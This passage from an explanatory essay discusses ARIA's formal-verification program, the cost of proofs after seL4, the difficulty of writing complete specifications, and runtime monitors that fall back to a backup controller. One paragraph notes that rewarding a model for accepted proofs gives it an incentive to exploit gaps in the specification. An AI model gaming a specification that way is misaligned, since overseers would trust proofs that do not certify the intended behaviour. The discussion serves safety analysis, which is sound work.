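The program has thus moved away from the physical world, where the world model is hardest to build, and toward software, where verification had already worked. ARIA attributed the change to the speed of AI progress and the urgency of cyberattacks, and existing projects on physical systems continued to their planned end, so the change does not show that physical modeling failed. However, the program will now provide less evidence on the question on which Hatfield-Dodds and Ammann disagree.

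This work should provide good evidence about verifying software. As a first demonstration, Dalrymple suggested a verified firewall for connections between power stations, water systems and other infrastructure. ARIA's 2026 funding call asked for teams to build verified components and for separate teams to attack them. If the components withstand the attacks and cost far less than seL4 did, cheaper proofs will have made formal verification, an old method, practical.

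### The specification still needs a reader

Automated proof addresses much of De Millo and colleagues' objection about labor. A model can write the tedious steps, a proof assistant can check them, and the model can redo the proof whenever the program changes. Their objection about the complexity of specifications still applies. The top-level specification of seL4 was about 4,900 lines long, more than half the length of the C code, and someone has to read it and decide whether it describes the right behavior.

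A small omission in the specification can make a correct proof worthless. If the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The specification also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input.

Dalrymple argues that a proof checker is much harder for an AI to cheat than a set of tests, because a proof must cover every case. The proof does cover every case of the program's behavior, but rewarding a model for accepted proofs still gives it an incentive to look for gaps in the specification. Language models can help write specifications, but in VERINA, a 2025 benchmark for Lean, the best model's specifications were both correct and complete only about half the time. Ammann acknowledges that as proofs become easier to produce, trust depends more on the specifications and assumptions,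 and the plan funds tools that help people find surprising consequences of both.

For physical systems, people also have to keep checking the world model. Ammann recommends a monitor that compares the model's predictions with what happens and switches to a simple backup controller when they differ. Hatfield-Dodds liked the idea but thought it pointless for anyone who really had a guarantee. A monitor would still be useful for the water tank, because it could detect the level rising by 5 centimeters in the first minute, when the model allows at most 3, and close the valve at 85 centimeters.
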